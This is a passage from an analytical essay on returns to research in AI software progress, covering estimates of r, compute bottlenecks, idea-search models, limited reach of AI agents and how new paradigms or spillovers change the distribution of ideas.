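Ho and Whitfill also measured the input as a mixture of OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, the input grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which gives an r of 0.96, half the estimate from counting papers. Changing the measure of input is therefore enough to move language models from one side of the threshold to the other.

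The output data have a different weakness, which is that researchers have only a single average growth rate for most fields and so must assume that progress was steady. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for steady progress quite weak and suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. They also note that earlier estimates of λ are often above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* gives central values from 1.26 to 2.14 for the four fields other than chess, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubled the pace of discovery. Researchers hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

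### How much depends on computing power for experiments

All the historical data come from years when computing power was growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. If experiments contribute two thirds of the effective research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, adding researchers alone gives a third of the measured r. This would lower their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and put all their central estimates below 1.

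Forethought reduced r by only a quarter for the same reason. Reducing it to a third of its original value, with the other adjustments unchanged, would lower the median from 1.2 to about 0.5.

Even the reduction to a third assumes that researchers can partly make up for a lack of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They measured how much more computing power the companies used per employee as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other, so the original threshold of r = 1 would apply.

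The result was very different under the assumption that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, an r above 1 would not be enough for progress to accelerate.

It is hard to choose between the results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI. This assumption weakens the second result most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant.

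### What the estimates say about the tail

Despite these problems, the estimates rule out some distributions of ideas. After a million independent draws, an exponential tail would give an r of about 0.07 and a normal tail about 0.04. Every central estimate is at least ten times larger, except the lowest of Tadepalli's estimates for four inputs. With an exponential tail, r could be as high as 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range, only for the first dozen draws.

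Accounting for duplication strengthens this conclusion. With the λ of 0.39 estimated for Stockfish, an exponential tail would give an r of only 0.03 after a million draws. The conclusion applies only when quality is measured in units of efficiency and the draws are independent rather than combinations of ingredients.

A Pareto tail would fit only with a very low index. For Stockfish, the index would equal b, or 0.48, so half of all record-breaking ideas should multiply efficiency by more than four. In fact, efficiency rose by an average of about 2% from one measurement to the next.

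A lognormal distribution can also give an r of 1.4 after a million draws, if quality varies enough. The logarithm of quality would need a standard deviation of about 7, so an idea one standard deviation above the median would be about a thousand times better than the median idea. Both this spread and the Pareto alternative, with an index of 0.71, are extreme. The two distributions would give the same r today but different values later.

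### How much drift the data could hide

The difference would take a long time to appear. If the lognormal's r is 1.4 after a million draws, 16 times as many draws would lower it only to about 1.27. At the recent growth rate of staff in leading AI companies, research effort takes a little over three years to grow 16-fold. The 90% interval for r in computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so a change of 0.13 would be too small to detect.

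Under the lognormal, r would fall below 1 after about 17 doublings of cumulative research, but would not reach the bottom of that interval until about 37. So r could fall below 1 long before an estimate this imprecise showed any decline.

A larger decline could already have happened without anyone noticing. Research input in computer vision grew nearly 600-fold between 2012 and 2022. Suppose that growth took the field from 1,700 draws to a million, with no duplication and a lognormal distribution wide enough to give an average r of 1.4 over the decade. Then r would have fallen from about 1.7 to about 1.2.

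The time to double efficiency would have lengthened from about 8 months to 11. Both figures fall well within the 95% interval for the 9-month estimate, which Tadepalli gives as 4 to 25 months. The estimate of r would be the same as if returns had been constant, because it uses only the average growth rate.

Stockfish has a detailed record, but it would not help much either in distinguishing a constant r from a declining one. If testing took the search from 100,000 draws to a million, a lognormal distribution with an average r of 0.83 would make r about 0.04 lower in the second half of the period than in the first, but estimates from the two halves would differ by about 0.3 by chance. The authors compared their model with one in which testing had no effect, but they did not compare a constant r with a declining one.

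Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving randomly chosen researchers more computing power and measuring how much more they discover. These could improve the estimate of r at one stage of the search, but testing whether r is constant would require repeating them after the field had done far more research. To detect the fall in r from 1.4 to 1.27 under the lognormal, both measurements would need standard errors of about 0.05, a third of the standard error for chess.

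## Is research really like independent draws from one fixed distribution?

The search model links r to the tail by assuming that draws are independent, that only the best one counts, that all researchers draw from the same distribution, and that nobody knows in advance which ideas are promising. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI research. Some of the errors only change how many draws a year of work amounts to, while others make r drift even if the tail is exactly Pareto.

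### Ideas that build on each other

A small change to a good training program usually produces another fairly good program, which the model of independent draws leaves out. Suppose a program has 20 settings with two options each, which makes about a million versions. If the settings don't affect one another, a researcher can find the best version by trying 20 changes, one per setting. If the quality of every version is instead an independent draw, changing one setting of a good program is no better than picking a version at random. By the symmetry argument behind the 1/K rule, one version in 21 is then better than all 20 versions that differ from it by one setting. A researcher who changes one setting at a time could get stuck at any of these roughly 50,000 versions.

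Researchers call such a map from designs to their quality a landscape. Cunningham and Shetty describe the random landscape in Kortum's model as degenerate, because the quality of the best idea so far fully describes the state of the search. In a landscape with hills, two programs of equal quality can have very different prospects for improvement.

*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares a well-implemented LSTM, an older language model design, with a rough first version of a Transformer. An automated search guided by scores would keep refining the LSTM, even though the Transformer might overtake it after some tuning. AI agents have made similar mistakes in practice. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, although the researchers had told them to explore for 48 hours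 before writing anything up (a second agent could waive the rule).

Where researchers choose to look also affects the tail. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that combine either similar or dissimilar ideas. Dissimilar ideas are harder to combine but lead to larger advances when they succeed. AI makes them easier to combine, but it also helps competitors displace each innovation sooner, which shrinks the reward for a large advance. Beyond some level of automation, companies in the model may go back to small, safe improvements. The paper also cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. The thickness of a measured tail may thus reflect incentives and tools as well as the supply of ideas.

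A defender of the search model can reply that the relevant distribution is the one researchers can reach from their current position. Evenson and Kislev's plant breeders, for example, could move to a new population. Returns then depend on how quickly improvements become rarer as quality rises. For r to stay constant, every doubling of quality must cut the chance of a given percentage improvement by the same factor. This requirement is weaker than independent draws but harder to check, because a field's past successes came from areas it has already left.

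### Gains that multiply

Researchers can often combine many improvements, as the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch project did with the changes it kept. The best single change would be a poor summary of such progress because it leaves out the gains from the others.

Suppose a program has M parts, each with its own frontier, and improvements to different parts multiply. Researchers divide their draws equally among the parts.

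1. Each part receives K/M draws, so with a Pareto tail its frontier is about (K/M)^(1/η).
2. Multiplying the M frontiers gives A = (K/M)^(M/η).
3. Doubling K multiplies A by 2^(M/η), so r = M/η.

With a single part, an r of 1 requires a tail index of 1 and very large records. With ten parts, an index of 10 is enough, and the median record improves its part by only 7%. High measured returns are therefore compatible with small individual improvements. (In Kortum's economy, productivity is an average over goods instead of a product, so r is 1/η however many goods there are.)

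Multiplication raises r but doesn't keep it constant. If the ten parts have exponential tails, r is 2.2 after a thousand draws in total, 0.87 after a million and 0.54 after a billion. Returns would be well above the threshold of 1 early in the search and below it later.

Improvements don't always multiply. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites code, sped up an important piece of the company's training software by 23%. If that piece had accounted for 5% of training time, the whole run would have become less than 1% shorter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the case of two necessary processes whose costs add:

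1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When costs add, the overall r is an average of the parts' returns, weighted by their shares of the cost. When gains multiply, the overall r is the sum of the parts' returns. The average changes over time because the parts that improve fastest become a smaller share of the cost. Suppose two processes start out equally expensive, with constant returns of 2 and 0.5. The overall r is 1.25 at first, then falls to 0.89 after one doubling of cumulative research and 0.67 after two, and it approaches 0.5 with further doublings.

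Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, probably those where results are easy to check. Progress could accelerate while AI improves those parts, then stall once the other parts account for most of the cost. They call this pattern a growth spurt. A low ceiling on efficiency would have the same effect. For example, software that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can only double its efficiency.

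### Trying the most promising ideas first

Researchers don't choose ideas at random, and AI may help them choose better. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a search through a vast number of combinations, such as molecules that might work as a drug. A predictive model, which could be human intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. Researchers test the most likely candidates first. They stop at the first success, or when the next test would cost more than its expected payoff.

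For example, suppose we expect two of 100 candidates to succeed, and each test costs 1% of the payoff from a success. If we can't tell the candidates apart, each has a 2% chance, so every test is worth its cost. A better predictor might give the top five candidates chances of 40%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%, leaving about 0.9% for each of the others.

| | No ranking | Good predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates worth testing | 100 | 5 |
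| Chance of finding a success | 87% | 74% |
| Average number of tests | 43 | 2.6 |
| Expected profit, as a share of the payoff | 43% | 72% |

The better predictor makes the search much cheaper and more profitable but slightly less likely to succeed, because researchers rationally give up earlier. Agrawal and colleagues note that a better predictor can raise or lower the number of candidates worth testing, and they give conditions under which it improves speed, cost and the chance of success together.

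Ranking also makes returns diminish faster. The chance of success is 2% on every test without ranking, but when the same candidates are ranked, it falls from 40% to 10% over five tests and then below 1%. Anyone who extrapolated from the first few tests would badly overestimate what the rest could find.

Candidate ideas can also differ in payoff. If two have the same expected value and cost the same to test, researchers should first test the one with the smaller chance of success and the larger payoff, because a big success would let them end the search. A field that tests ideas in this order will tend to find its largest improvements early.

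In the long run, though, a predictor may not affect r. If it always makes a draw ten times as likely to beat the frontier, each draw counts as ten. The frontier rises once, by a factor of 10^(1/η), and r stays at 1/η. r changes only if the predictor's advantage grows or shrinks as research accumulates. If every doubling of cumulative research increased that advantage by 20%, r would be 26% higher.

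There is some evidence that predicting which ideas will work speeds up AI research, but not yet of how that advantage changes over time. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), researchers used a language model to rank an AI research agent's ideas before using computing power on them. The guided agent needed about 15 hours to match what the unguided one achieved in 24, so each guided hour was worth about 1.6 unguided hours. Prediction should also work better in some sciences than in others. *AI in Science*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, contrasts biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where informative anomalies are rare.

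Agrawal and colleagues call Jones's combinatorial model ingenious and present ranking as an alternative to it. The two could also be combined, because Jones's model works only if researchers ignore bad recipes, and a good predictor would help them do that.

### Researchers who cannot replace one another

The leading researcher in Tadepalli's objection to headcounts, whom no number of first-year students could replace, is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. How serious the objection is for the search model depends on how the students' distribution of ideas differs from Radford's:

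- If Radford is ten times as likely as a student to exceed any given quality, ten students are a perfect replacement. We can count Radford's draws as ten each, and r is unaffected.
- If Radford's ideas have a Pareto tail with an index of 1 and the students' ideas have an index of 2, one of Radford's draws is worth ten of theirs at a frontier of 10, but a thousand at a frontier of 1,000.
- If the students' ideas have an upper limit, no number of students can replace Radford beyond it.

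In the second case, r can rise without anyone becoming a better researcher. Suppose leading researchers make 1% of the draws. They account for 9% of improvements at a frontier of 10, where r is about 0.52, and 91% at a frontier of 1,000, where r is about 0.92.

It is hard to tell how much researchers differ in quality. Top researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that small differences in quality could explain this. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they find the same two insights. If the company has around a billion users, the third insight can be worth an enormous salary, even though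 the superstar is only 50% better.

The example weakens the case for huge differences in ability but supports Tadepalli's claim that quantity can't always make up for quality. Quality and quantity are still interchangeable within each task in Tadepalli's own model. Tadepalli considers this more acceptable than assuming they are interchangeable across research as a whole. The model also includes AI systems with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency.

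### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty's model takes the case of an upper limit and applies it to AI agents. Ideas are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly, while agents are fast but can only reach the lower branches. Nobody can pick the same apple twice. The share of ideas still to be found is:

share remaining = h e^(−s_H x_H − s_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−s_H x_H)

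Here h is the share of ideas within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and s_H and s_A are how fast they find ideas per dollar. The first term covers the low ideas, which both can find, and the second covers the high ideas, which only people can find. People and agents each find ideas in proportion to how many remain within their reach, so the exponential terms shrink by a constant percentage with each additional dollar.

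Suppose there are 1,000 ideas and agents can reach 400 of them. Per million dollars, agents search ten times as fast as people (s_A = 1 and s_H = 0.1). The table compares a project using only people with one using only agents.

| Total spending | Ideas found by people | Ideas found by agents | r for people | r for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 95 | 253 | 1 | 0.68 |
| $2 million | 181 | 346 | 1 | 0.39 |
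| $3 million | 259 | 380 | 1 | 0.20 |
| $5 million | 393 | 397 | 1 | 0.04 |
| $10 million | 632 | 400 | 1 | below 0.01 |

For the same money, agents find more ideas than people until spending reaches just over $5 million, after which people find more. The first $1 million spent on agents yields as many ideas as $2.9 million spent on people. Doubling the spending on agents yields only as many as $4.2 million spent on people, so a second agent adds less than the first.

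The cheapest plan is to use agents first and then switch to people. The switch should come when both find ideas at the same rate per dollar, which happens once spending on agents reaches:

x_A = (1/s_A) × ln[h(s_A − s_H) / ((1 − h)s_H)]

In the example, this is ln 6, or about $1.8 million. By then agents have found 333 of the 400 ideas within their reach, and with another million dollars they would find only 42 more.

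Now suppose a new generation of agents can reach 600 ideas, 267 of which have not been found. The agents find 169 of these with the first million dollars, 62 with the second, and 23 with the third. Each model generation therefore brings a jump in progress, followed by sharply lower returns.

### When agents' returns collapse

The r columns in the table use Cunningham and Shetty's conversion from the share of ideas found, a, to the level of technology, A = [ln(1/(1 − a))]^(1/b). The table assumes b = 1. With people alone, the logarithm equals s_H x_H, so A is proportional to x_H^(1/b), which is the Jones law without duplication. The constant r for people therefore follows from the conversion and is not a finding. For agents, the same conversion gives an r that starts at 1 and falls towards zero as they run out of ideas within reach.

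A single r doesn't work in this model because the level of technology doesn't determine what happens next. Agents find 380 ideas after $3 million of work and people find 380 after about $4.8 million, and A is the same in both cases. But agents taking over from people at that point would still find about 250 low ideas, whereas agents continuing their own work would find only 20. Forecasters who estimate r from human research and then apply it to a workforce of agents assume that this difference doesn't matter.

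The evidence for limited reach comes mostly from optimisation tasks. On one task in a benchmark called AlgoTune, an agent sped up a program 142-fold, but only by replacing slow code with calls to a standard library. Cunningham and Shetty estimated, from what they describe as a very loose reading of the evidence, that in March 2026 agents could advance well-studied problems by as much as a professional could in a week to a month.

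METR (2026) later used the nanoGPT speedrun to measure the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. According to The Decoder, that budget was in the low thousands of dollars for the best agents, compared with about $250,000 for all the human work on the contest. At the margin, people spent very roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement. The tests included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not the newer Opus 5. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues, a limit found in one model is not evidence about the next, so researchers should repeat such tests with every new generation.

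The apple-picking curve is almost straight at first, so early results can look like constant returns. Scientists working with Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data, reported in *Kosmos* (2025) that the number of valuable findings rose in proportion to the number of research cycles, up to 20. If 20 cycles found a tenth of the ideas within reach, the last cycle would be only about 10% less productive than the first, which would be hard to detect.

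Epoch AI points out that the model assumes that researchers search independently and find ideas in proportion to how many remain, whereas real researchers coordinate and differ in what they are good at. Tadepalli objects that it treats AI labour as abundant, so in the model, making agents cheaper to run hardly matters once they have found all the ideas they can reach.

### Why progress could still look smooth

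Agents' returns could collapse after every model release without any sign of it in yearly figures. Suppose each new model brings new ideas within reach, and agents find half of the remaining gains from them every month. If a new model arrives once a year, half of the year's progress comes in the first month and less than 1% in the last five. If a model with a twelfth of the gains arrives every month instead, the yearly total is the same, but progress is equal every month.

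Cunningham and Shetty give frequent releases and constant updates to the software around the models as reasons to expect smooth progress. People also use AI to speed up their own work, and human discoveries can create new opportunities for agents. The basic equation leaves out both effects.

A forecaster could therefore fit a constant r to the totals and get good predictions for years. But that r would mainly measure how quickly new models extend the agents' reach, and much of this growth has come from more computing power. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for only 46% of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Without new hardware, agents would have to extend their successors' reach through their own discoveries.

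Cunningham and Shetty work out when this would be enough. In the self-improving version of their model, once agents have found a minimum number of ideas, the next generation's reach rises in proportion to the ideas found so far. Suppose every ten ideas extend that reach by one branch. If each branch holds 12 ideas, reaching one new branch lets the next generation reach 1.2 more and the generation after that another 1.44, so progress accelerates. If each branch holds eight, the gains shrink to 0.8 of a branch, then 0.64, and eventually total only four branches beyond the first. Whether progress accelerates depends on how densely ideas lie just beyond the current reach, so it could speed up in one part of the tree and stall in the next.

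Cunningham and colleagues list rapidly diminishing returns to agents' work among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. However, in a METR note (2026), two of its authors say that none of the possible reasons for an acceleration to fizzle out has overwhelming evidence behind it, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What remains of the search model

Despite most of these objections, we can still calculate returns from how rare better ideas are, as long as we consider only the ideas that researchers can reach. For r to be constant, additional conditions must hold, and these differ from case to case.

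| Feature of real research | What still holds | What a constant r requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas build on each other | Returns depend on how rare improvements are near the current best idea | Each doubling of quality makes those improvements rarer by the same factor |
| Gains multiply | Each part of the technology has its own frontier and tail | Pareto tails and a fixed number of parts |
| Costs add | The same | The parts keep their shares of the total cost, or all have the same returns |
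| Researchers test the best candidates first | A good predictor multiplies the number of effective draws | The predictor's advantage stays constant or grows by a fixed percentage with each doubling of research |
| Researchers differ in ability | The searchers with the thickest tail eventually set the pace | All searchers have the same tail index |
| Agents reach only some ideas | The model still describes people's search, and the agents' search within their reach | New models extend that reach steadily as research accumulates |

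## In what ways could a new paradigm change the distribution of ideas?

A *paradigm* is a basic approach that determines which ideas researchers can try. When a field adopts a new paradigm, those ideas change, and r may change too. Some paradigm changes raise the frontier once but leave long-run returns the same, while others change r permanently.

Sugarcane breeders went through several such changes. Before they learned to cross cane plants, nearly every plant was a copy of its parent, so yields clustered around the current level. Evenson and Kislev explain that random crossing greatly increased the variance among seedlings, and that choosing the parents, and later breeding for local soils and climates, raised the average.

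### One distribution for all technologies

Jones doubts that the distribution needs to change. Every past, present and future technology has some productivity, and together these make up one fixed distribution. Jones argues that when people talk about a shifting distribution, they mean that ideas come in a certain order. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. The combinatorial model already allows for this, because new ideas become ingredients of later recipes.

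In that model, the semiconductor is like any other ingredient. It doubles the number of possible recipes, and if recipe quality has an exponential tail, it raises the typical frontier by 0.69 times the average quality of a recipe. Recipes that contain it are no better on average than recipes that don't, so r is the same before and after its invention.

But a new paradigm usually matters because many of the ideas built on it are better than the old ones. In Jones's terms, recipes that share an ingredient would have correlated qualities. Jones assumes independent draws and leaves correlation for later work, but expects the results to hold if the correlation dies off quickly. Within a paradigm, it might not die off quickly. The distribution of all possible technologies may well be fixed, but r depends on the part researchers are sampling, which can improve. Jones notes that a shifting distribution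 would be easy to add to the model.

A model with a fixed distribution can still fit real data. In *Quantitative Growth Effects of Subsidies in a Search Theoretic R&D Model*, Bental and Peled (2002) model firms that pay for random draws from a fixed distribution of untried technologies. Better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more draws, so growth can continue even though each improvement costs more to find than the last. They chose the parameters to match output, labour and capital in Israel's business sector between 1975 and 1990. The model also came close to matching the sector's productivity growth and research spending, which they had not used to set the parameters. This is only weak evidence that the distribution was fixed, because an improving distribution with a thinner tail could produce the same growth.

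### A better scale with the same tail

The simplest real change is a paradigm that makes every idea s times as good. A Pareto tail x^(−η) then becomes s^η × x^(−η), so the index η stays the same. Gabaix (2009), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, lists this among the basic properties of such tails.

Suppose researchers have made a million draws from an old paradigm with the tail function 1/x, so the typical frontier is a million. They then switch entirely to a new paradigm with the same index and 100 times the scale, so its tail function is 100/x. One new draw in 10,000 beats the old frontier, so the new paradigm catches up after about 10,000 draws, or 1% of the number made from the old one. After n draws, its typical frontier is 100n.

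| Total draws | Draws in the new paradigm | Typical frontier | r measured over the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 1 million | 1 |
| 2 million | 1 million | 100 million | 6.6 |
| 4 million | 3 million | 300 million | 1.6 |
| 8 million | 7 million | 700 million | 1.2 |
| 16 million | 15 million | 1,500 million | 1.1 |

Within each paradigm, r is 1, because doubling the draws doubles the frontier. The 6.6 reflects the change of scale, since a hundredfold improvement is 6.6 doublings. The later figures are above 1 because total research includes a million draws from the old paradigm that no longer matter. When total draws double from 2 million to 4 million, draws in the new paradigm triple from 1 million to 3 million.

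If K₀ is the number of draws before the switch, the returns at any point after the new paradigm has overtaken the old one are:

r = (1/η) × K/(K − K₀)

This is 2 when total research has doubled since the switch and 1.14 when it has grown eightfold, so measured returns stay too high for some time after the jump ends.

A forecaster who averaged the three doublings after the switch would estimate r at about 3.2. At that rate, the next three doublings would raise the frontier another 700-fold, but they would actually raise it only ninefold.

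Fields with thin tails depend most on new paradigms, because a change of scale is worth far more there relative to ordinary research. Suppose a field has made a million draws from an exponential distribution, and a new paradigm doubles the scale. A thousand draws in the new paradigm are enough to match the old frontier, and a million take the field as far as a trillion would have in the old one. The switch also temporarily restores returns within the paradigm, which had fallen to 0.07 in the old one but are 0.14 after a thousand draws in the new one.

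### A different tail index

A new paradigm can also change how quickly ideas get rarer as quality rises, but only if it improves exceptional ideas by a larger factor than ordinary ones. Gabaix's rules imply that random improvements often don't do this, because multiplying each idea's quality by an independent factor with a thin tail leaves the tail index unchanged.

Two of the other rules do change the index. Raising quality to a power divides the index by that power, as a change of yardstick does. If an idea is only as good as the worse of two independent features, the indices of those features add up. Suppose one idea in ten scores above 10 on each feature, and both features have an index of 1. Then one idea in a hundred scores above 10 on both, and the combined index is 2. A paradigm that let researchers improve the features separately would bring the index back to 1 and raise r from 0.5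 to 1.

Plant breeders have a technique of this kind. Evenson and Kislev (2005) explain in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* that breeders can search for a trait on its own, such as resistance to the tungro virus in rice, and then transfer it to another variety by repeated crossing. They don't have to find a single plant with both resistance and high yield.

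The next table compares three possible successors to the old paradigm in the worked example. Their scales are set so that each reaches a frontier of 100 million after a million draws.

| | New index 2 | New index 1 | New index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws needed to match the old frontier | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| r over the first doubling of total draws | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| r over the second | 0.79 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
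| r over the third | 0.61 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Eventual r | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A forecaster who looked only at total progress after one doubling could not tell these paradigms apart. With an index of 0.5, every doubling of research within the paradigm quadruples the frontier, so r stays at 2. With an index of 1, the frontier makes the same initial jump, but progress then returns to its old rate.

Early results could even mislead researchers about a paradigm's long-run returns. The paradigm with the worst long-run returns overtakes the old frontier first, after about 100 draws. The one with the best long-run returns needs a thousand times as many, and its median idea is 5,000 times worse than the old paradigm's. Researchers who judged it by a few typical attempts would probably give up on it.

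A new paradigm with a thinner tail need not lower returns forever, because researchers can go back to the old one. With the new index of 2, old and new draws are equally likely to succeed once the frontier reaches ten billion, which takes about ten billion draws. Beyond that point, old draws are more likely to succeed. This follows from another of Gabaix's rules, that the thickest tail dominates when several are combined.

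### A higher upper limit

Many technologies have a ceiling that depends on the approach, and a new paradigm may raise it without making ordinary ideas any better. Take a tail with an index of 1 that is cut off at a limit L:

1. For a large L, the tail function is about 1/x − 1/L.
2. Setting it equal to 1/K gives the typical frontier: 1/Z = 1/K + 1/L.
3. A 1% increase in K then raises Z by 1 − Z/L percent, so r = 1 − Z/L.

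Returns (r) equal the share of the limit that researchers have not yet reached. If the limit is one million, three million draws give a frontier of 750,000, so r is 0.25.

Suppose a new paradigm raises the limit to 100 million. There is no sudden jump, because the new paradigm needs about 760,000 draws of its own to match the old frontier. But measured returns recover to 2.0 over the next doubling of total research, then fall to 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6 over the following four. They exceed 1 at first only because the count of draws in the new paradigm started from zero, and r within that paradigm never rises above 1.

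By the third doubling, the measured r of 1.1 is hard to distinguish from the 1.2 in the example with a better scale. But r settles at 1 in that example, while here it keeps falling until another paradigm raises the limit again.

### Research that improves its own distribution

Paradigms can change gradually rather than in separate steps. With spillovers, as in Kortum's 1997 article, this happens as research itself improves the distribution that later ideas come from.

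Returns stay constant if the shift is a power of cumulative research. Suppose that after k draws, the tail function has risen by a factor of k^g:

1. Draw number k exceeds quality x with probability k^g × x^(−η).
2. Adding up the probabilities for K draws gives about K^(1+g) × x^(−η)/(1 + g).
3. The typical frontier is the x at which this sum equals 1, so Z^η is proportional to K^(1+g).
4. Therefore r = (1 + g)/η.

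When g = 0, r = 1/η, as before. When g = 1, each doubling of research also doubles the chance that a draw exceeds any given quality, and r is 2/η.

We therefore can't separate the thickness of the tail from the strength of spillovers by measuring r. The table gives three combinations that all produce an r of 1.4.

| Tail index | Spillover exponent g | Median improvement from a record | Expected records per doubling of draws |
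|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 164% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 41% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 15% | 4.9 |

The last two columns could help tell the combinations apart. The size of a record depends only on the tail, whereas spillovers make records more frequent, raising the chance that the next draw after K draws is a record from 1/K to (1 + g)/K. A researcher who knew the number of ideas tried and the size of each record could therefore estimate η and g separately. This method would not work for a technology with many parts whose gains multiply, because such a technology also produces frequent small improvements.

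The last row also requires extremely large spillovers. At g = 6, each doubling of research makes a draw 64 times as likely to exceed any given quality.

### How much new ideas owe to old ones

Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, offer a reason why spillovers might take this form. In their model, an inventor combines an original contribution z with an insight from an existing technology of quality q′:

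quality of the new idea = z × q′^β

The original contribution has a Pareto tail with index η. The exponent β measures how much the insight matters. At β = 0 the insight makes no difference, and the model reduces to a version of Kortum's without spillovers. At β = 0.5, an insight four times as good makes the new idea twice as good on average.

If insights come from the best technologies already in use and the flow of ideas grows at a steady rate, long-run growth is that rate divided by (1 − β)η. So r = 1/((1 − β)η), which corresponds to g = β/(1 − β). With a tail index η of 4, r is 0.25 at β = 0, 0.5 at β = 0.5, 0.83 at β = 0.7 and 1.25 at β = 0.8. Small errors in β change r a lot at the upper end of this range.

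Buera and Oberfield built the model to study trade, which exposes producers to foreign technology. When a closed economy opens up, its stock of knowledge grows faster for a while and stays permanently higher than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. Access to better insights therefore has the same kind of effect as increasing the scale of the distribution of ideas. A lasting change in r would require a change in β or in the distribution's tail.

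### A distribution that keeps pace with the frontier

The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* goes further and assumes that the distribution rises with the frontier, so the lowest possible quality of a new idea is always a fixed fraction χ of the best existing quality.

The chance that a draw succeeds is then χ^η, however advanced the technology. If χ is 0.1 and η is 3, one draw in a thousand succeeds, and the average success improves quality by 50%. Forty draws a year produce, on average, 0.04 successes and 2% growth a year, so a constant research effort is enough to sustain exponential growth.

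In this version r rises as research accumulates, because each draw adds the same expected percentage to quality and each doubling of research involves more draws than the last. With the numbers above, r is about 1 after 3,000 draws and 10 after 30,000. In Buera and Oberfield's formula, r also grows without limit as β approaches 1.

In the American data that Kortum set out to explain, productivity growth did not rise along with the number of researchers. That is evidence against spillovers this strong, but it is compatible with partial spillovers.

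Spillovers also may not stay equally strong. Kortum cites Caballero and Jaffe, who used patent citations to estimate spillovers and found that successive cohorts of patents generated smaller ones. If g declines, r declines too, even if the tail is exactly Pareto.

### Improvements from outside the field

Plant breeding gives some direct evidence of how research improves the distribution that later searches draw from. Evenson and Kislev call this "recharge". Specialised programmes collect wild and traditional plants, cross related species and develop breeding lines, which other breeders then use as parents. The aim is to shift both the average and the upper tail of the varieties those breeders can find. Evenson and Kislev compare recharge to the hybrid method in maize, which the economist Zvi Griliches called the "invention of a method of invention", because farmers got no usable variety until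 breeders had applied the method to local conditions.

Their data cover the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in developing countries from the 1960s. International research centres employed less than 5% of the scientists but bred 36% of the new varieties, and supplied a parent for another 20%. The paper relates the number of varieties from each national programme to its number of breeders and the stock of earlier varieties, for five crops between 1965 and 1996. With no earlier varieties to draw on, doubling the number of breeders added about 3.4 new ones. With 25 international varieties it added about 6.8. (The average stock for wheat was 19.)

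International varieties thus made additional breeders more productive. A country's own earlier varieties helped less than a third as much, and in an alternative estimate their effect was indistinguishable from zero. The figures count varieties but don't measure their quality, and countries with good growing conditions may simply release more varieties of both kinds. Still, the figures illustrate why r is hard to interpret, since a field can owe much of its progress to improvements that its own research did not produce.

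In an extreme case of Evenson and Kislev's original model, basic research raises the whole distribution by a fixed amount each period, while an applied team runs a fixed number of trials. They prove that the technology in use eventually improves at exactly the rate set by basic research. Running more trials each period increases the technology's lead over the distribution, but not its eventual rate of improvement.

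For example, suppose ideas have an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and basic research shifts the whole distribution up by 0.1 per period. Technology settles about 4.6 above the bottom of the distribution with ten trials per period, and about 5.3 above it with twenty. Doubling the applied effort therefore brings a one-time gain of 0.7, after which technology again rises by 0.1 per period. A forecaster who attributed all the progress to applied research would greatly overestimate what more applied research could achieve.

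### Searching for paradigms

New paradigms may also result from a search. *Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) models researchers who choose between looking for a major discovery and refining the discoveries they already have. The choice depends partly on how much a new discovery costs relative to a refinement.

We can combine this idea with the search model by treating each paradigm as a draw. Suppose the scales of paradigms have a Pareto tail with an index of 1, while ideas within each paradigm have an exponential tail. Researchers try 1,000 ideas in every paradigm before moving to the next:

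- Within a paradigm, r is 0.43 after ten draws, 0.22 after a hundred and 0.14 after a thousand.
- The best idea in a paradigm is typically about 6.9 times its scale.
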